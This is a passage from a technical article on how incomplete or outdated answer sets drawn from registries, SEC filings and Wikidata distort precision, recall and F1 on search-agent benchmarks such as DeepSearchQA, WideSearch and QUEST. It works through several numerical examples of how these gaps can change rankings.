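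| US phase 3 drug trial that stopped recruiting six months ago, with an unchanged record | No | Yes | No |

Four of the five missing trials are absent even though everyone followed the rules, so stricter enforcement would not complete the list.

Missing and outdated entries can also offset each other in the total. Suppose 100 trials are recruiting and the registry lists 79 of them, the same share as in the sample from high-impact journals. If 19% of the trials it lists as recruiting had closed, the list would have about 98 trials. It would look almost complete but lack 21 open trials and include 19 closed ones. These rates come from different samples, so they only illustrate how the two faults combine.

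Registries can be less reliable as answer keys for narrower questions. A question about trials recruiting in one city depends on each hospital's status, and updates from local sites can take about five months to appear, according to *Conceptual Framework to Support Clinical Trial Optimization and End-to-End Enrollment Workflow*. Registries would also be a poor answer key for a question about trials that stopped early. *Premature trial discontinuation often not accurately reflected in registries* examined 173 published trials that had stopped early and found that only 45% were labelled as discontinued in the registries.

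A benchmark maker can avoid most of these problems by asking which trials ClinicalTrials.gov listed as recruiting on a given date. The registry is then complete by definition, because the question is about its contents. But this tests whether an agent can use one database, not whether it can find every trial open to patients.

### Companies in SEC filings

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, publishes companies' reports in a database called EDGAR. A company generally has to file if it lists securities on a US exchange, sells them in a registered public offering, or passes certain thresholds for assets and number of shareholders. Most private companies do none of these, so EDGAR doesn't list every company in a sector.

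One DeepSearchQA question asks the agent to use SEC filings to find which of four toy companies, Jakks Pacific, Hasbro, Mattel and Funko, had the highest debt-to-capital ratio in 2023. The filings work well here because all four companies file, so gaps elsewhere in the database don't matter. They couldn't answer the same question for all toy companies, because Lego is privately owned and doesn't file.

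Gupta and colleagues' other example of an exhaustive task is a list of all semiconductor companies with a price-to-earnings ratio under 20 and a presence in Southeast Asia. The ratio needs a share price, which excludes most private companies but not companies that trade abroad and don't have to file in the United States. Infineon, a German chipmaker with a large factory in Malaysia, left the New York Stock Exchange in 2009 and ended its SEC reporting. A gold set taken from EDGAR would omit it even if its ratio were under 20.

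An answer set taken from EDGAR can also include wrong members. Investment funds and shell companies file reports, and old filings stay in the database after a company closes or merges. The SEC's industry codes help sort the filers, but each company has only one main code. Apple's code is for electronic computers, for example, although it also designs its own chips. EDGAR is therefore a suitable answer key for "Which companies with the SEC's semiconductor code filed an annual report for 2024?" but not for "Which companies design semiconductors?"

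### How DeepSearchQA uses official data

Expert annotators wrote DeepSearchQA's questions by hand, covering 17 fields. Many questions name an official source, such as Statistics Canada or the US road safety agency. Others need share prices or economic growth figures from commercial websites, and one asks for certain Dizzy Gillespie records in Discogs, a volunteer-edited music database. The benchmark as a whole therefore doesn't test agents against registries.

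In one question, the agent must use World Bank data for 2023 to list every country with between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, leaving out any country without immunisation data for that year. The last instruction makes the closed-world assumption explicit. A country that vaccinated 95% of its children but has no figure in the data is correctly absent, because the question defines the set by what the World Bank recorded.

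The annotators' answers were verified in three phases. First, three reviewers researched the questions independently. Their answers were then compared with the answer key. If there was a difference, a third phase determined whether the key needed correcting, the reviewer had made a mistake, or the question was ambiguous. Gupta and colleagues removed the ambiguous questions.

These reviewers had to build the list themselves, so they could find missing members, which the workers who checked QAMPARI's answers could not. But when a question names a source, all three are likely to use it. Their agreement is then good evidence that the annotator read the source correctly, but much weaker evidence that the source was right. That is enough for a question that says "according to", but when the question is about the world, all three can repeat the source's omissions.

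### How annotators built WideSearch's tables

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relied more on open searching. Its 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, each require a table as the answer. Annotators chose and clarified questions from real users, and for each question an annotator searched the web exhaustively to compile the gold table. The researchers discarded any question that a language model could answer completely from memory, and any that took a person less than ten minutes or fewer than ten web pages.

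Only some of the resulting sets have official bounds. One task is to collect the admission requirements of the Ivy League universities in the United States and the Group of Eight in Australia. Each group has a fixed membership of eight, so the list of universities is clear, but the requirements have to come from the universities' own pages. Another task is to list every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, and its gold table has 533 rows. No authority registers concerts, so the annotators had to decide when the list was complete.

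In the last stage, the researchers had both the scoring program and human experts rate a commercial system's answer to each task. If the two ratings were less than 95% similar, they revised the task or its gold table. This check mainly tests whether the program scores as a person would. If the experts graded against the gold table, as they did in a later test of the program, both they and the program would mark a real concert as wrong if it was missing from the table, and the ratings would still agree.

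Repeated searching protects better against missing rows. Wong and colleagues write that several annotators worked on the gold tables over multiple rounds of searching, revising and cross-checking. Ten other people each worked alone on two tasks, with any tools and as much time as they wanted, and only 20% of their tables matched the gold table exactly. Some of the mismatches could be due to errors in the gold tables, but a table compiled by one person would probably have contained a mistake.

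Any remaining gap in an answer table can carry over to benchmarks that reuse it. *DeepWideSearch* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts 135 of its 220 questions from WideSearch tasks. It replaces a name in each task with a puzzle that the agent has to solve first, and keeps the original answer table. Seven annotators checked that the new questions were clear and that each puzzle had only one solution, but these checks don't test whether the table has every row. For the other 85 questions, annotators made new tables, which took about 30 minutes each, while people in a WideSearch study needed an average of 2.33 hours per task. The new tables are smaller, averaging about 248 cells compared with 451 for WideSearch by Lan and colleagues' count, but the difference in time is proportionally much larger.

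### Registries compared with crowd-edited sources

Neither type of source is better in every respect. The table compares a registry that confers membership (such as a list of licensed banks), a registry that records events, and volunteer-edited sources.

| | List of licence holders | ClinicalTrials.gov | Wikidata and Wikipedia categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Complete for current licences, apart from clerical errors | Lacks exempt trials and those whose organisers didn't register | Depends on what editors chose to add |
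| Delay | Time between a decision and its publication | Legal deadlines, which organisers often miss | No deadline |
| Definition | The terms of the licence | Legal definitions that can differ from ordinary usage | Editors' practice, which can vary between entries |
| Duplicates | Rare if each holder has one number | One trial can have records in several registries | Editors can merge duplicates when they notice them |

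The sources also differ in who can correct them. Anyone who notices a missing statement in Wikidata can add it. On ClinicalTrials.gov, staff review records and can ask for corrections, but the trial's organisers have to make them, so an error can remain even after other researchers have found it. The organisers have a reason to respond, since false or missing information can lead to a fine. The FDA's *Pre-Notices for Potential Noncompliance* describes the letters the agency sends to those who may have broken the rules.

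Like crowd-edited sources, trial registries tend to miss obscure trials. Trials without an industry sponsor are more likely to be missing. *Towards full clinical trial registration and results publication* also cites a review of respiratory journals in which single-centre trials were more likely to be registered late or not at all.

Combining registries recovers some missing trials but creates duplicates. In the sample from high-impact journals, 18% of the registered trials were in more than one registry. Matching the records is difficult because they often don't refer to each other. Fleminger and Goldacre found 11,988 trials on both ClinicalTrials.gov and the EU register, but the EU records included the matching US number for only 24.3% of them. A benchmark maker who relied on that field alone would have counted about 9,000 trials twice. The EU register also had a separate record for each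 country where a trial took place, and no overall status for the trial. If a gold set contains two records for one trial, an agent that correctly lists the trial once appears to have missed one.

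## Entries that have gone out of date

ClinicalTrials.gov still lists some finished trials as recruiting. *Knowledge Graphs* calls this kind of outdated entry a problem of timeliness, which is separate from whether the value was right when it was entered. A benchmark adds a further delay because its gold set doesn't change when editors update the source.

### Three ways to be out of date

A source may already be outdated when the benchmark maker copies it, so the answer set can be wrong from the start. *The CIA lost track of who runs the UK* (Bowden, 2022) describes a directory of world leaders that the US Central Intelligence Agency claimed to publish weekly. In January 2022, the directory still listed a Governor of Aruba who had left office in 2016 and a central bank governor dismissed in 2009.

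Facts may also change after a list is copied, as when the Catholic Church created three Mexican cathedrals in 2019. For *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) took questions whose answers can change from five older single-answer benchmarks, used a program to search the web for the current answers, and compared them with the answer keys in July 2025. In four of the benchmarks, between 24% and 37% of the keys for these questions were outdated. The figure for the fifth, BoolQ, was 64%, which is hard to accept because its questions have yes-or-no answers, and random answers would disagree with the key only about half the time. The search program also made some mistakes. In a manual check of 105 answers, about 90% matched the evidence it had found.

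Jiang and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the current answer but was marked wrong because the answer key was out of date. Across the eight models tested, this happened on 8% to 24% of the changeable questions. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, perhaps partly because it had also extracted the "current" answers from the search results. In principle, the rate can't exceed the share of outdated keys, and a model that always gave the current answer would reach that share. An agent that searches well is therefore likely to lose more points to outdated keys than a model that answers from older training data.

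Finally, a question with no date may have two defensible answers. A benchmark written in 2019 might ask "Which countries are members of the European Union?" and list 28. The United Kingdom left in January 2020, so that list is correct if the question is read as of 2019 but has one country too many if it is read as of today.

Taking a new copy of the source helps only when the facts have changed since the last copy. The new copy will still contain any errors that remain in the source, and it won't make clear which date an undated question refers to.

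### How a former minister stays on the list

Wikidata records an office on the page of the person who holds it, with a "position held" statement that can have a start date and an end date. A query for current ministers usually looks for statements without an end date, using a line such as:

```
FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?statement pq:P582 ?end }
```

The line treats anyone with no "end time" (P582) recorded as still in office, which applies the closed-world assumption to dates.

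When one minister replaces another, editors have to add an end date to the statement on the former minister's item and a new statement to the successor's item. The list of current ministers will still include the former minister if nobody adds the end date, and will omit the successor if nobody adds the new statement. Adding the new statement can take longer, because an editor may first have to create an item for the successor or the office. For example, Bowden found that Wikidata had no item for Bolivia's Minister of Education.

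A missing end date can mean several things. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026) explains that an undated statement usually holds for the subject's whole lifetime, as with the number of floors in the Eiffel Tower, but may hold only at present, as with the thickness of a glacier. If the statement is that someone holds an office, the end date may also be missing because nobody has entered it.

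One remedy is a time limit for positions with no recorded end date. EveryPolitician, a database of politicians run by OpenSanctions, includes people in such positions only if they took office within the past 40 years, according to its *Editing Wikidata*. This removes the oldest errors, but few ministers serve for anything like 40 years. A ten-year limit would remove more former ministers, but also some who are still in office.

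*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), which tests how language models handle facts that have changed, uses a stricter rule that rejects records without start or end dates. This suits questions about past office holders, but it doesn't work for a gold set of current ministers, whose records should have no end date.

These gaps were common when Bowden checked Wikidata. In about half the world's countries, at least 80% of the key people had items, but for about half of those, nothing showed which offices they currently held. Many of the existing statements had no dates or listed people as current office-holders years after they had left. Bowden then spent months correcting the data, so the figures are now old. But OpenSanctions' *Wikidata contains many gaps in its political data* (2026) still describes missing positions as common, especially for politicians in smaller countries, though it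 gives no rate.

### One change of minister and four possible scores

Suppose a country has ten ministers, and Vega replaces Soto in March. In April, a benchmark maker takes the list of current ministers from Wikidata as the answer set. One agent correctly lists Vega and the nine others. Another copies a page from February and lists Soto with the same nine. The agents' scores depend on whether Wikidata's editors had added Vega and removed Soto by the time the list was taken.

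| Changes recorded in Wikidata | Gold set | F1 of the current list | F1 of the February list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soto's departure and Vega's arrival | Nine others and Vega | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Only Soto's departure | Nine others | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Only Vega's arrival | Nine others, Soto and Vega | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Neither | Nine others and Soto | 0.90 | 1.00 |

If editors have recorded neither change, the scorer wrongly penalizes the agent with the current answer for including Vega and omitting Soto. The agent that copied the old page gets a perfect score for a list that includes a former minister. If editors have recorded only one of the two changes, both agents get the same score, even though only one gave the current answer.

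### An audit of Wikidata's answers

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the size of a language model from how many obscure facts it knows, using 1,400 factual questions with one answer each. After a first round of testing, Li checked the answer to every Wikidata question in the three most obscure of the benchmark's seven levels against other sources. Li gives the sample as 557 questions, but the paper's breakdown shows 557 Wikidata questions across all seven levels and 341 in those three, so the check probably covered about 341.

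Li sorted the faulty questions into five kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wikidata is wrong | Roku, a streaming company, has its headquarters in Los Gatos, although it moved to San Jose in 2019 | Correct the answer |
| The benchmark's program took the wrong date | 1905 for the founding of the George Eastman Museum, although Wikidata has 1947 | Correct the answer |
| The question is ambiguous | "In what year was Putnam founded?", which could mean a town or a county | Add a detail, such as the state |
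| The fact is in dispute | Vietnam as the country of Loaita Cay, which China and the Philippines also claim | Drop the question or accept Wikidata's choice |
| Several answers are correct | One of the three founders of the Cinémathèque de Tanger | Accept any of them |

Ambiguity was the most common problem. Outdated facts count as wrong answers, as do plain mistakes and sculptures credited to the foundry that cast them. Incomplete answers would be more serious in a question that asks for a set. If the benchmark asked for all the founders of the Cinémathèque, a gold set with one name would leave out the other two.

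About 75% of the headquarters questions had outdated answers. The paper doesn't give the number of headquarters questions, but it was probably small. The reliability figures for each type of fact come from four rounds of checking that covered 93 questions in total, so the 75% could be as few as three out of four. These were also single-answer questions, mostly about little-known entities, so the rate can't be assumed to hold for Wikidata as a whole, or even for the headquarters of well-known companies.

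Every answer about where a river ends passed the web check, as did about 95% of founding years. These facts don't normally change, so an answer that was right when an editor entered it stays right. But when a company moves, its item is out of date until someone edits it. This suggests more caution about set questions like "companies based in San Jose" than about ones like "museums founded in 1947".

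Li made 119 changes, rewording 64 questions, replacing 51 and correcting 4 answers. Finding the replacements took ten rounds of queries. In each round, Li collected candidates from Wikidata, tested them on six language models to gauge their difficulty, and checked promising ones on the web. One round produced nothing because the queries timed out. In the early rounds that mixed many types of fact, 62% to 72% of the checked candidates passed. When Li kept only the most reliable types, 11 of 12 passed in one round and all 18 in another.

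The later rounds improved mainly because Li selected different facts, not because Wikidata's weak entries got better. That selection makes the benchmark more accurate but favours facts that seldom change, so a set benchmark built the same way would be a poor test of whether an agent notices recent changes.

Correcting the answers also moved each corrected question down two levels from the most obscure level, because models that had given the right answer were no longer marked wrong. A wrong answer key can therefore make a question look harder than it is.

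### Frozen copies of Wikidata

A benchmark maker can keep later changes to a source from affecting the benchmark by giving the agent a fixed copy to search. *Wikidata Search Traces* (Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues, 2026) uses a snapshot from February 2026 with about 48 million items and 262 million facts linking them. A program builds the questions from this snapshot, the agent searches it through 13 functions, and the scorer takes the correct answers from it.

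Most of the questions have one answer, but some ask for a group, such as all the drivers in a race, or for the number in that group. If the snapshot lacks a driver, the agent can't find that driver there, so it won't be wrongly marked as mistaken unless it adds the name from memory. The answer set still has a hidden omission, because the driver was in the real race.

The program also checks that each description fits exactly one item, and that removing any newly added condition would make it fit at least one more. Chenene and colleagues point out that these guarantees hold only for the frozen snapshot of the graph. If an editor adds a second matching race in March, the description fits two races on live Wikidata but still fits one in the snapshot. The score therefore measures how well an agent can search the snapshot, and an entry that was outdated in February still counts as the correct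 answer.

Comparing two snapshots of a source can show which gold sets need checking. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) generates single-answer questions from facts that were added or changed between May and August 2025. It also records each snapshot's timestamp and hash, a short code that identifies the exact file.

Wikidata entries can change even when nothing in the world has. *MQuAKE* (2023) compared copies from April 2021 and April 2023 and found that most differences came from how editors organise the data. One such edit changed the class of the *Encyclopédie*, the eighteenth-century French work, from "encyclopedia" to "written work", which would have removed it from a gold set of encyclopedias.

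### Dated questions and scheduled updates

Adding a date to the question makes its meaning clear. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* pairs each question of the form "Who is the mayor of this city?" with a version that begins "As of" a stated time and asks who was mayor. A list of ministers as of 1 April likewise stays correct when the cabinet changes in May. A year alone can be too vague, because two people may have held the office that year.

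A question with several conditions may need several dates. One question from Gupta and colleagues asks for English cities that meet a list of requirements. It uses house prices from a 2023 index and employment figures for 2022, and it excludes cities that introduced a clean air zone before January 2024.

Adding a date to a query doesn't make up for dates missing from the source. A query for ministers as of 1 April has to include everyone who started by then and has no earlier end date listed, so it still returns a minister who left in March if nobody recorded the departure.

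Another approach is to keep the question about the present and update the answers. *GISA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 373 search questions. Annotators labelled each question "stable", meaning that the answer should not change for at least three years, or "live". They labelled 150 as live, including 17 of the 50 set questions, and the researchers promise to update those answers every month. If an answer changes just after an update, the key can be wrong for nearly a month. Answers labelled "stable" may also change sooner than the annotators predicted.

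Programs can update answers more often. *LiveSearch* (2026), a benchmark of financial questions, stores each question with a program that computes its answer. The questions contain only relative dates, such as "the most recent trading day", and the programs run again every day. It saves each day's answers in a dated file that is not changed afterwards. A ranking is valid only if every agent answered the same questions and was scored against the answers for the same date. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) computes the answer from a live website at evaluation time.

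Frequent automatic updates leave almost no time for the answer to go out of date, but the program that collects the data depends on the website's layout. OpenSanctions recalls that mySociety, the British charity that ran the original EveryPolitician, warned that new governments often bring new websites and data formats, which sometimes break such programs. An automatic list of ministers could therefore fail just when the ministers change. The program also copies any outdated entries in its source, and Bowden found that even official sites are often out of date.

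### When the agent searches today's web

The problem is worst when an agent searches the live web to answer an undated question and the scorer uses an old list. *DR-Arena* (2026) criticises fixed answer keys for penalising agents that correctly find fresh evidence. Suppose a cabinet of ten replaces a different minister every three months. A perfect answer would score an F1 of 0.90 against the original list after three months and 0.60 after a year. Newer agents are tested later and would lose the most points, so a ranking that combined old and new results would favour older agents.

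Letting the agent see only pages dated before the benchmark maker copied the list doesn't recreate the web as it was then. *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make predictions, explains that such a filter removes pages that existed at the time but have no date, and keeps pages that somebody has rewritten without changing the date, such as a preview of a game that now contains the final score. A government's page of ministers could likewise still be dated 2021 and name someone who took office last week.

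*ForecastGym* avoids this by running its searches at the chosen time and saving the results, so everything in the record was available then. Searching archived pages later is less reliable, because the search engine may use a newer index or ranking. However, a later agent can't get saved results for a search that nobody ran at the time. A benchmark maker without saved results can still put a full date in the question so that the agent knows which cabinet to look for, and the current web may have a page that lists its members.

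## How a gap in the answer list changes a score

We can use simple arithmetic to work out how much missing and wrong entries in a gold set change precision, recall and F1, and when they make the worse of two systems score higher.

### When a random share of the members is missing

In the simplest case, the gold set contains nothing false, it includes a share r of the true members, and every true member had the same chance of being included. Bekker and Davis (2018) call the last assumption "selected completely at random" in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey of methods for training classifiers when only some of the positive examples are labeled.

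Take an answer with true precision p and true recall q. A share p of its items is correct, and on average the gold set contains a share r of those, so the expected measured precision is p·r. The gap affects recall twice, and the two effects cancel. The gold set contains only a share r of the answer's correct items, but it is also only r times as long as the true set. On average, then:

- measured precision = p · r
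- measured recall = q
- measured F1 = 2prq / (pr + q), approximately

A perfect answer has p and q both equal to 1, so its measured precision is r, its measured recall is 1, and its F1 is 2r / (1 + r). F1 is 0.97 if the gold set has 95% of the members and 0.89 if it has 80%.

If r is known, dividing measured precision by r corrects the score. Without r, as Bekker and Davis point out, the listed members are enough to estimate recall but not precision or F1. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) describes the same problem for knowledge graphs, where the number of missing facts is unknown. r could be calculated from an estimate of class size, but that estimate might be badly wrong, as the jackknife estimate was for Mexico's cathedrals.

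### A complete answer that loses to a shorter one

Suppose 50 items correctly answer a question and the gold set contains 40 of them. The table compares three answers, none of which contains a wrong item.

| Answer | True F1 | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 members | 1.000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.889 |
| Only the 40 members in the gold set | 0.889 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
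| 40 members found independently of the gold set | 0.889 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.800 |

The complete answer scores lower than the one that omits the ten unlisted members, a fifth of the total. Those ten are counted as wrong in the complete answer (false errors), which lowers its precision, while the second answer loses no points for leaving them out (hidden omissions).

An agent is unlikely to leave out exactly those ten by chance, but it would do so if it copied the page the benchmark maker used. The third answer is as incomplete as the second but scores 0.2 lower, because the items it omits differ from those missing from the gold set.

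The first two answers have each other's scores because F1 is symmetric. It equals 2|S ∩ G| / (|S| + |G|), which doesn't change if you swap the submitted set S and the gold set G. A perfect answer's measured F1 therefore equals the F1 that the gold set would get against the true set.

### When the source and the system miss the same members

Gaps are seldom random. Bekker and Davis describe a more general assumption, "selected at random", under which a member's chance of having a label depends on its characteristics. In a gold set, the characteristic that matters is often fame.

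Suppose 25 of the 50 members are well known and 25 are obscure, and the gold set contains all the well-known ones and 15 of the obscure ones. Three agents each find 35 members and return nothing wrong, so each has a true recall of 70% and a true F1 of 0.82. Each agent is as likely to find an obscure member that the gold set omits as one that it contains.

| What the agent finds | Expected matches with the gold set | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured F1 |
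|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 well-known members and 10 obscure ones | 31 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 35 members regardless of fame | 28 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 10 well-known members and all 25 obscure ones | 25 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The first agent's measured recall is too high because it finds 78% of the listed members but only 40% of the unlisted ones. Its measured precision is too low, and the two errors happen to offset each other, so its F1 is almost right. The last agent gets the lowest score even though it did the harder research.

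Yang and colleagues express this dependence as a correlation, ρ, between a fact being missing from the answer key and a model predicting it. In the notation used here, their formula becomes:

measured recall = q − ρ · √( q(1 − q)(1 − r) / r )

If ρ is zero, measured recall is correct. ρ is about −0.33 for the first agent and about +0.33 for the last. Yang and colleagues give two reasons why ρ may not be zero. The missing facts may cluster around certain entities about which the model also had less training data. Or a model may already have helped to fill the graph, so that the facts still missing are the ones similar models can't predict.

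The same problem arises in scoring document searches. In *CMASS*, a suite of search tests on a fixed collection of 553 million documents, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) treat unjudged documents as irrelevant. They warn that this can make precision too low and recall either too high or too low.

### False members in the gold set

A gold set can also contain items that don't belong, such as former cathedrals. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, work out what happens when some of the examples labelled positive are really negative. Suppose a share b of the gold set is true and the rest is false. If an agent finds a share q of the true entries and returns a share f of the false ones, then:

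measured recall = b · q + (1 − b) · f

A correct answer has q = 1 and f = 0, so its measured recall is b. Suppose the gold set has the same 40 true members as before, plus four former members. The complete and correct list of 50 then has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 40/44, or 0.91, and an F1 of 0.85. If the agent adds the four former members to its answer, its F1 rises to 0.90, and an agent that copies the faulty gold set exactly gets an F1 of 1.0.

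Jain and colleagues treat the false entries as a random sample of all negatives, which makes f the system's ordinary false positive rate. That rate would be far too low for the false entries in a gold set. An agent looking for cathedrals will hardly ever return a random building, but it may well return a church that many web pages still call a cathedral. Their method for recovering the true scores would therefore need a separate estimate of f for such entries.

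### Intersections, unions and exclusions

When a benchmark builds its answers from several lists, errors in those lists carry over into the answers. As an example, suppose two categories, A and B, each have 100 true members, 40 of which belong to both. Each category includes only 80% of its true members, and the gaps in one are independent of the gaps in the other. *QUEST* uses all four forms in the table, as well as combinations of three categories.

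| Question | True members | Expected entries in the gold set | Wrong entries | F1 of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0.89 |
| A or B | 160 | 134.4 | 0 | 0.91 |
| A and B | 40 | 25.6 | 0 | 0.78 |
| A but not B | 60 | 54.4 | 6.4 | 0.84 |

If each category independently lists 80% of the items that belong to it, an item that belongs to two categories appears in their intersection only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), because both must list it. With three categories, the share falls to 51%. A union misses an item that belongs to both categories only 4% of the time, because either listing is enough.

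When a question asks for members of A that are not in B, gaps in the categories leave true answers off the list and put wrong ones on it. Of the 100 members of A, 60 are outside B and are the true answers. Category A records 48 of them. The other 40 are also in B and should be excluded, but each one stays on the list if A records it and B doesn't. The chance of that is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, so the list has on average 6.4 wrong entries and 54.4 entries in all. An answer that gives exactly the 60 true members then has a precision of 48/60, or 0.80, and a recall of 48/54.4, or 0.88.

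Gaps distort the score more when the exclusion should remove more members. If 80 of the 100 members of A were also in B, there would be 20 true answers. The gold set would have 16 of them and 12.8 wrong entries, so a perfect answer would have an F1 of 0.66. An agent that ignored the exclusion and returned all 100 members of A would score 0.45, although its true F1 is only 0.33. The question is meant to test whether agents apply the exclusion, but the gaps shrink the F1 difference between applying it and ignoring it from 0.67 to 0.21.

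Treating the gaps as independent is again a simplification. If editors left the same obscure items out of both categories, the intersection would keep 80% of its members and the exclusion would have no wrong entries. If no item were missing from both, the intersection would keep 60%, and the exclusion in the table would have eight wrong entries. Overlapping gaps therefore do less harm here than gaps that don't overlap, but they make hidden omissions more likely if agents miss the same items as the editors.

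### Which rankings survive

If the gaps are random, measured precision (p·r) rises with true precision (p), and measured recall equals true recall (q). A system with both higher precision and higher recall than another therefore still scores higher on both, on average, whatever share of the correct answers the list contains (r). The ranking can change only when one system has higher precision and the other has higher recall.

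Suppose a set has 50 members. One system returns all 50 plus 12 wrong items, while another returns 40 members and no wrong items. Their true F1 scores are 0.893 and 0.889, so the first is slightly better. If the gold set contains a random 80% of the members, independent of which ones the second system found, the scores become 0.784 and 0.800, so the second appears better. Ten of the first system's correct items now count as errors, compared with eight of the second's. The gold set is also smaller than the true set, which favours the shorter answer.

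Bekker and Davis describe a measure that avoids this reversal. It divides the square of the recall by the share of all candidates that the system returned, which makes it proportional to true precision times true recall. For two systems answering the same question, dividing by the number of items returned gives the same ranking. The first system scores 0.0161 (1/62) and the second 0.0160 (0.64/40), so they are ranked correctly. But the measure depends on the gaps being random. The system that copied the 40 listed members would score 0.025 (1/40) and still beat the complete answer, which would score 0.020 (1/50).

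Chance adds further errors, since one gold set may happen to contain more of the answers a system finds than another set would. These errors average out over many questions. Yang and colleagues calculated how many questions are needed for mean reciprocal rank, with 43 true answers per question, 35% of them missing from the gold set, and models that identify about 70% of the true answers. To keep the risk of ranking two models in the wrong order to 5%, a benchmark would need 1,140 questions if the models differed by five percentage points, and 28,500 if they differed by one.

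This is partly because the measure depends heavily on the top few places in the ranking, which true answers missing from the list can occupy. Under the same conditions, their approximation gives a perfect model only about 0.22 and a model that identifies 70% of the answers about 0.19. F1 separates the two models better, at about 0.79 and 0.67, so their calculated question counts shouldn't be applied to benchmarks whose answers are sets.

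They also tested whether real models swap ranks when the answer key has gaps. Since no real graph is certain to be complete, they generated a family tree of 6,004 people in which a program could deduce every relationship. They trained 18 models and scored each against the complete key and against keys with facts removed at random. With the density of facts reduced to 75%, some versions of one model outscored another model on the complete key but scored below it on the incomplete one. When they used one model's predictions to choose which facts to remove, the gaps affected the other models more unevenly.

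In this last case the error is in the expected score, so adding questions doesn't remove it. If one agent relies on the same source as the gold set and another doesn't, a benchmark ten times as large will give more precise scores but still rank the agents in the wrong order.

### Why whole-set success suffers most

Gupta and colleagues also report how often an agent's answer matches the gold set exactly. Under this measure, a perfect answer fails whether the gold set is missing one member or twenty.

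If each of n true members independently has probability r of being in the gold set, the set is complete with probability rⁿ. A perfect system's expected success rate can be no higher than this.

| Share of members in the gold sets | Approximate F1 of a perfect system | Exact matches, 10 members per question | Exact matches, 50 members per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 | 90% | 61% |
| 95% | 0.97 | 60% | 8% |
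| 80% | 0.89 | 11% | Almost none |

The loss would be smaller if the gaps were concentrated in a few lists. Suppose each question has ten correct answers and 5% of all answers are missing. Half the lists would be incomplete if each incomplete list lacked one answer, but only a tenth would be if each lacked five.

Gupta and colleagues reported in January 2026 that their best agent had an F1 of 81.9% but matched the gold set exactly on only 66.1% of questions. They attribute the difference to agents that stop too early or add wrong items. Both certainly happen, but as the table shows, a perfect agent would have a similar difference if the lists had small gaps, so the difference alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

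If a share d of the answer lists is faulty, each system's measured rate of exact matches can differ from its true rate by at most d in either direction. A lead of more than 2d therefore cannot be due to faulty lists alone. OpenRouter (2026), in *DeepSearchQA search results on OpenRouter*, gives no partial credit and fails any answer with an item outside the reference list. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol on all 900 questions with each of two search engines, and the model scored 73.6% with one and 69.0% with the other. It would take at least 21 faulty lists to account for that difference, and 21 would be enough only if nearly all of them favoured the same engine. OpenRouter warns that small differences are noisy under such strict grading.

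### When systems become as accurate as the list

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's lists are faulty, and a system is equally likely to find the true answer whether or not the list is sound. A system that finds the true answer for 20% of the questions will match the gold set on 19%, so one of every 81 recorded failures comes from a faulty list. A system that finds it for 96% will match on 91.2%, and faulty lists will account for 4.8 of the 8.8 percentage points it loses, or more than half. The same lists account for a larger share of the second system's failures because it makes fewer real mistakes.

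Agents have come close to this stage. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues adapted 71 DeepSearchQA questions to their document collection and checked the answers for missing and wrong members. GPT-6.1 Sol got all but seven exactly right (90.1%), so a faulty list for one of the questions it answered correctly would have raised its recorded failures from seven to eight. Two smaller models, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B, scored 39.4% and 38.0%, a difference of one question. One faulty list could erase that difference but would barely change GPT-6.1 Sol's lead of about 50 points. Qwen and Gemma tie if the scorer also accepts incomplete sets with no wrong items, which adds 15.5 points for Gemma, 14.1 for Qwen and 2.8 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

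Moonshot's model Kimi K3 has an F1 of 95.0% on the full benchmark, according to LLM Reference's 2026 leaderboard. If every question asked for a set and the gold sets' only fault was missing members, an agent that returned exactly the true members could reach that score only if the gold sets contained about 90% of them. If the gold sets were less complete, an agent could score 95% only by leaving out some of the same members.

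At this level, F1 can also discourage an agent from finding more members. Adding an item raises the expected F1 only if the chance that the gold set contains it is greater than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.20, that chance only has to exceed 10%, so almost any true member is worth adding. At 0.90, it has to exceed 45%, and the remaining members are likely to be obscure ones that the source also lacks. If an agent has found the 40 listed members in the earlier example and then adds the other ten, its true F1 rises from 0.889 to 1.0, while its measured F1 falls from 1.0 to 0.889.

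## What re-checking of answers marked wrong has found

Arithmetic can show how much a gap of a given size would lower a score, but finding out how often systems lose points for correct answers requires researching the rejected answers again. A scorer may reject a correct answer because the gold set lacks it. It may also reject one that the gold set lists under a different name, which is a fault in the scoring rather than the source.

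### Correct answers among QUEST's false positives

Malaviya and colleagues re-checked errors on *QUEST*, whose answer lists come from Wikipedia categories. They sampled their best search system's mistakes on the validation queries and judged 1,145 query-page pairs themselves. The sample included false positives, which were pages the system accepted or ranked too high according to the answer list, and false negatives, which were listed pages it missed.

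Of the false positives that were re-checked, 28.8% were judged relevant after all. In 97.7% of these cases, the page had never been in the answer set because editors hadn't put it in the category. In the rest, crowd workers had removed it when they rated the answers. It is a little surprising that the workers' decisions explain so few of the false errors, because they often disagreed and removed almost a quarter of the film and book answers.

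The other 71% were real mistakes, though many were near misses. When a query had two conditions, most of the irrelevant pages that the system accepted met one of the conditions.

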